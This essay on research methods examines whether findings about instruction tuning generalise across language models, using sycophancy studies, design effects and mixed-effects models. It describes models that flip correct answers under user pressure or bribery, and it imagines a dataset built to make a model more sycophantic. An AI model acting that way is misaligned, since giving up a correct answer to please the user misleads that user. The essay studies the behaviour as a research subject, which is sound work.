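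Suppose that the true effect varies between questions with standard deviation σ_q and between pairs with standard deviation σ_m. If Q questions are put to M pairs, the variance of the average effect is roughly

σ_q²/Q + σ_m²/M + σ_e²/(QM),

where σ_e is the remaining noise. Adding questions shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. If σ_m were 20 points (an invented figure), the differences between 23 pairs alone would give a standard error of 20/√23, or 4.2 points, and an interval of about ±8.2. That is enough to make the sign of a 7-point benefit uncertain, even with a million questions.

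Some of the study's other findings held when De Marez and colleagues resampled the model pairs as well as the questions. One is that the tuned model had the higher margin under pressure in 83.4% of comparisons. Another is the lower flip rate when users stated their own belief. The same dataset can therefore support a general claim about one outcome but not about another.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called the underlying mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies his argument to claims about GPT-4, retells an example that Clark took from Coleman. An experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them and finds that some measure, such as response time, is significantly higher for the nouns. Another experimenter picks different words and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Each result may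 hold for the words tested without showing anything about nouns and verbs in general.

Statisticians call a factor fixed if its particular values are the ones of interest, and random if those values stand in for a larger population. Yarkoni suggests that a factor should be treated as random if a replication could use different values without changing the research question. By this test, the choice of models is a random factor in any study that makes claims about language models in general. For example, repeating the sycophancy study with six other model families would not change its research question.

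Yarkoni uses a replication of a well-known psychology experiment to show the risk of generalising from a single stimulus. At 31 sites, more than 2,000 people watched a video of a crime. Those who then described the criminal's appearance were worse at recognising him later than those who did an unrelated task. But every site used the same video. When Yarkoni added a variance of 0.05 for differences between videos, less than the 0.075 he estimated between sites, the interval for the effect expanded to include zero. He had to assume a value because nobody can estimate how much videos differ from only one. Similarly, a researcher who tests a single pair of models on thousands of questions can't estimate how much the effect varies between pairs.

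Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect,

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of observations in a cluster, such as all the answers to one question, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the number of observations by DEFF gives the number of independent observations they are worth. If ρ were 0.1, the 28,704 comparisons would be worth about 850 with questions as the clusters, but only about 230 with model pairs as the clusters.

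The usual tests also give too many false positives when there are few clusters. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12% when the clusters are 11 to 20 models. The paper cites about 50 clusters as a standard minimum. The sycophancy study has 23 pairs and only six families.

### How many exceptions could remain

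Suppose that all 23 pairs had improved. If r is the share of exceptions among all such pairs, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of 23 is (1 − r)²³. Setting this to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 0.12.

Even with no exceptions among the pairs tested, tuning could therefore still harm about one model in eight. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 pairs without an exception, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

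In the actual record, tuning helped 17 of 23 models, or 74%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 54% to 87%. That seems just enough to support the claim that tuning helps most models.

Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but models in the same family share most of their data and methods. The 23 pairs come from six families, an average of 3.8 per family. If the correlation between pairs in a family were 0.3, the design effect would be 1.85 and the 23 pairs would be equivalent to about 12 independent ones. The interval for 74% would then run from 46% to 90%, so tuning might help fewer than half of all models. If tuning had helped in all 23 pairs, the upper limit on the rate of exceptions would rise from 12% to 21%. If pairs from the same family always agreed, there would in effect be only six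 observations, and that limit would be 39%.

The calculations also assume random sampling, but the pairs are models that developers chose to release, with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models, closed models and models that don't exist yet had no chance of being included. No formula can correct for that, so the figures are best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty about new models.

### A study that would support a bounded claim

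A narrower claim is easier to support. Suppose researchers want to show that supervised tuning followed by preference tuning lowers the flip rate in decoder-only models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They could take base models of about 1, 4, 16 and 70 billion parameters from each of eight families and tune them with three recipes, running each recipe three times on each model. That makes 8 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 288 tuning runs. Because they do the tuning themselves, they need only the base models from the developers.

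| Element of the study | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same recipe at every size | Larger models did better only because they had different tuning |
| Pairs at 1 and 70 billion parameters | The effect had already reversed at an end of the claimed range |
| Eight families | The effect depends on one developer's pre-training data |
| Three recipes | The effect depends on one tuning dataset |
| Checkpoints after each stage | One stage accounts for the whole effect, or two stages partly cancel out |
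| Repeated runs | The result is an accident of one random seed |
| Base models given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text | Any further training would have had the same effect |
| A forecast registered before testing an unseen size | The researchers chose the trend to fit the results |
| A search for exceptions where they are most likely | The sample missed the models that tuning harms |

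The learning rate can vary with model size even when the recipe is the same. Small models are more sensitive to such settings, so a fixed rate might put some sizes at a disadvantage. The researchers could fix the data and the order of stages, and use the same thorough procedure to choose the settings for each model.

Three tuning recipes are a small sample, given how much recipes differ. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored between 4% and 40% on GSM8K, depending on its tuning data. The three recipes should therefore differ as much as the claim's scope allows. If all three used data generated by the same chatbot, testing them would show little more than testing one.

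Studies of released models often lack a full set of checkpoints from the tuning stages. Of the six families in the sycophancy study, only OLMo 2 had base, supervised, DPO and final versions at matched sizes, so De Marez and colleagues compared only the base and final versions. Researchers who do the tuning themselves can save a checkpoint after each stage.

For the registered forecast, the researchers could fit the trend to the three smaller sizes and publish a predicted effect, with an interval, for 70 billion parameters before testing any model of that size. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4's coding scores. They should also say in advance which results would count against the claim.

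The analysis should estimate how much the effect varies as well as its average. A mixed-effects model does this by combining fixed and random effects, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of a math benchmark, recommends such models as a remedy for Clark's fallacy. Here a simple version would be

D = μ + βx + u_f + v_r + w_q + e,

where D is the tuning effect, μ is its average at x = 0, x is the logarithm of model size and β is the trend. The terms u_f, v_r and w_q are the deviations of a particular family, recipe and question from the average, and e is noise.

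Suppose the average effect at some size is a 7-point benefit and the standard deviation between model families is 5 points. Ignoring estimation error and differences between tuning recipes, 95% of new families would have effects between −3 and +17, and tuning would harm about 8% of them. Testing more models would make the average more precise but would not reduce the share of families harmed. The spread between families therefore matters more for a claim about every model than the precision of the average.

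Even if tuning helped in all eight families, up to 31% of families could still be exceptions, by the earlier calculation. Looking for exceptions where they are likely can reduce this doubt more than a larger random sample can. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that evidence supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Suppose tuning harms 10% of all models. A random sample of 23 would contain no exceptions about 9% of the time. If researchers know of a group in which half the models would be exceptions, a random sample of just five from that group would contain none only 3% of the time.

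In the results so far on factual sycophancy, tuned models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were easier to push, and tuning hardly changed the flip rate under bribery. A severe test would therefore concentrate on very small models, bribes and questions on which the base model only slightly prefers the correct answer. If tuning helped there too, that would support the claim much more than another dozen tests on 14-billion-parameter models. However, choosing tests this way assumes that the proposed mechanism is roughly right, and it could miss exceptions that have some other cause.

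### Ninety tuned models from three base models

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, made a serious attempt at breadth, tuning 90 models to find out whether instruction tuning gives a model new abilities or only makes it easier to use the ones it has. A base model usually fails complex tasks when given only a question, so they put solved examples in its prompt and compared its scores with those of tuned models that saw no examples. The tuning data covered 37 tasks in the format used for FLAN.

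For LLaMA-2 13B, the main model Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied, the scores of the base and tuned versions were significantly correlated across tasks. Of six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, both versions did better than chance on the same ones. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning "does not lead to fundamentally novel capabilities" and that pre-training data limits what tuned models can do.

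They tried several ways to break the correlation. They made the prompts more complex, translated them into Scottish Gaelic and replaced informative labels such as "Premise" with "Input 1". Both the base and tuned models got worse. They also trained some models to write their own solved examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. This tested whether tuned models could work out what a new task required, separately from whether they could solve it.

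The number 90 makes the evidence look broader than it is, because all the tuned models come from three base models: LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. The tuned models differ in their tuning data, format or random seed, and only LLaMA-2 13B had repeated runs. This is unusually thorough evidence about tuning LLaMA-2 13B, but a claim about language models in general would rest on three base models from two families, the largest less than twice the size of the smallest. All the tuning was supervised, so the results provide no direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

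The correlation is also not strong enough evidence for the conclusion. Suppose guessing gives 25% on each of three tasks. A base model scores 25%, 30% and 40%, and its tuned version scores 45%, 60% and 80%. The rank correlation is 1, yet only the tuned model does better than guessing on the first task. If pre-training set the limit on what a tuned model can do, there would be no such task.

The agreement on BIG-Bench tasks is more relevant because it concerns that kind of exception. But by the earlier formula, six tasks with no exceptions are consistent with an exception rate of up to 39%, even if the tasks were a random sample. Bigoulaeva and colleagues chose three of them because earlier researchers had classed them as emergent, which makes the test more severe than a random choice might have been. But a 13-billion-parameter model may be too small to do those tasks after any tuning.

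In another experiment, they varied how closely the tuning tasks resembled the test. Models did better on tasks closer to their tuning data, but the trend was not statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significance to having only two target tasks. As before, the sampling unit is the task, so repeated runs can't make up for having too few tasks.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also argue that their findings contradict claims that language models pose an existential threat. Those claims are mostly about much more capable models with other kinds of training, so this conclusion requires extrapolating far beyond the model sizes and tuning stages they studied.

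### Whether a universal is attainable

If "instruction tuning" covers every possible dataset, hardly any interesting universal statement about its effects can be true, because a developer could deliberately build a dataset that produces a counterexample for nearly any behaviour. For example, a developer could write thousands of conversations in which the assistant gives up a correct answer as soon as the user objects, then tune a model on them. This would be instruction tuning by the usual definition, and the model would almost certainly become more sycophantic.

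A researcher could fairly reply that her claim was only about reasonable recipes if she can identify those recipes without looking at their results. For example, she could exclude any dataset in which more than 1% of responses endorse a false claim, and check this before tuning. But if she excludes recipes because they made the model worse, no result can count against her claim.

A universal statement about a finite list of existing models is easier to justify, because researchers can test every pair on the list. It would be useful to anyone choosing among those models, but it would not cover later releases.

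A claim can also be general if it states the condition on which the effect depends. For example, Shapira and colleagues prove that under ideal preference tuning, sycophancy on a question rises if and only if m₁, which measures the rewards of agreeing responses, is larger than m₀, the same measure for corrections. This result has no exceptions for small models, particular families or unusual preference data, and a version of it covers any behaviour scored within fixed limits.

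Although the theorem is general, a researcher has to check its condition again for each model and can't use the theorem to predict whether the condition will hold in a larger one. The proof also assumes that tuning finds the best possible trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the base model, which real training only approximates. If a model broke the rule, that would show that its training had fallen short of this ideal, but it wouldn't disprove the theorem.

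Some general statements have no exceptions because they are true by arithmetic. For example, tuning raises a model's margin under pressure whenever it adds more to the truth margin than to the push, because the margin under pressure is defined as the truth margin minus the push. This helps organise the results but predicts none of them. The most useful general claims fall between arithmetic truths and unrestricted claims. Their conditions can be checked before tuning, and the outcome could still prove them wrong. One candidate is "Preference tuning increases sycophancy in any model whose agreeing responses earn higher average rewards", which could fail because the effect of strong tuning depends on more than the average reward.

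### Stating the scope of a claim

In 2017, the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a "constraints on generality" statement, in which the authors say which people, materials and procedures they expect their findings to cover, and why. Yarkoni cites them when he observes that psychology papers almost never state the expected limits of an effect.

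For a study of instruction tuning, such a statement would name the model families, the range of sizes, the tuning stages and recipes, and how the researchers prompted the base models. It would also say how far beyond these the authors expect the result to hold. That expectation may be wrong, but it gives other researchers a definite claim to test. The statement is less useful if it appears only near the end of a paper whose title is an unqualified generalization.

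Surveys need a similar discipline, since they often omit the limits of the findings they summarise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, used a "scope-preserving rule". The review recorded each finding together with the conditions under which it was obtained, such as the dataset version or the models tested, and kept only a narrower claim if a paper didn't give those details. It labelled findings from a single model family as model-specific. It also allowed that one study may provide strong evidence that an intervention worked but weak evidence that it would work in other models. Under such a rule, a survey that reported gains from instruction tuning at every scale would have had to mention FLAN's losses.

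The conclusion that instruction tuning "does not lead to fundamentally novel capabilities" could be rewritten in the same spirit:

*After supervised tuning on 37 tasks in the FLAN format, LLaMA-2 13B scored above chance on the same BIG-Bench tasks, out of six, as its base version did with solved examples in the prompt. Scores before and after tuning were also correlated in LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. We did not test larger models or reinforcement learning.*

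This version is longer and less striking, but it keeps the main finding and makes clear what would count against it. A single task that the tuned LLaMA-2 13B could do and the prompted base model couldn't would be an exception to the pattern in the first sentence. Repeating the comparison on LLaMA-2 70B, which Meta also released as a base model, would show whether the pattern holds for a model about five times as large.
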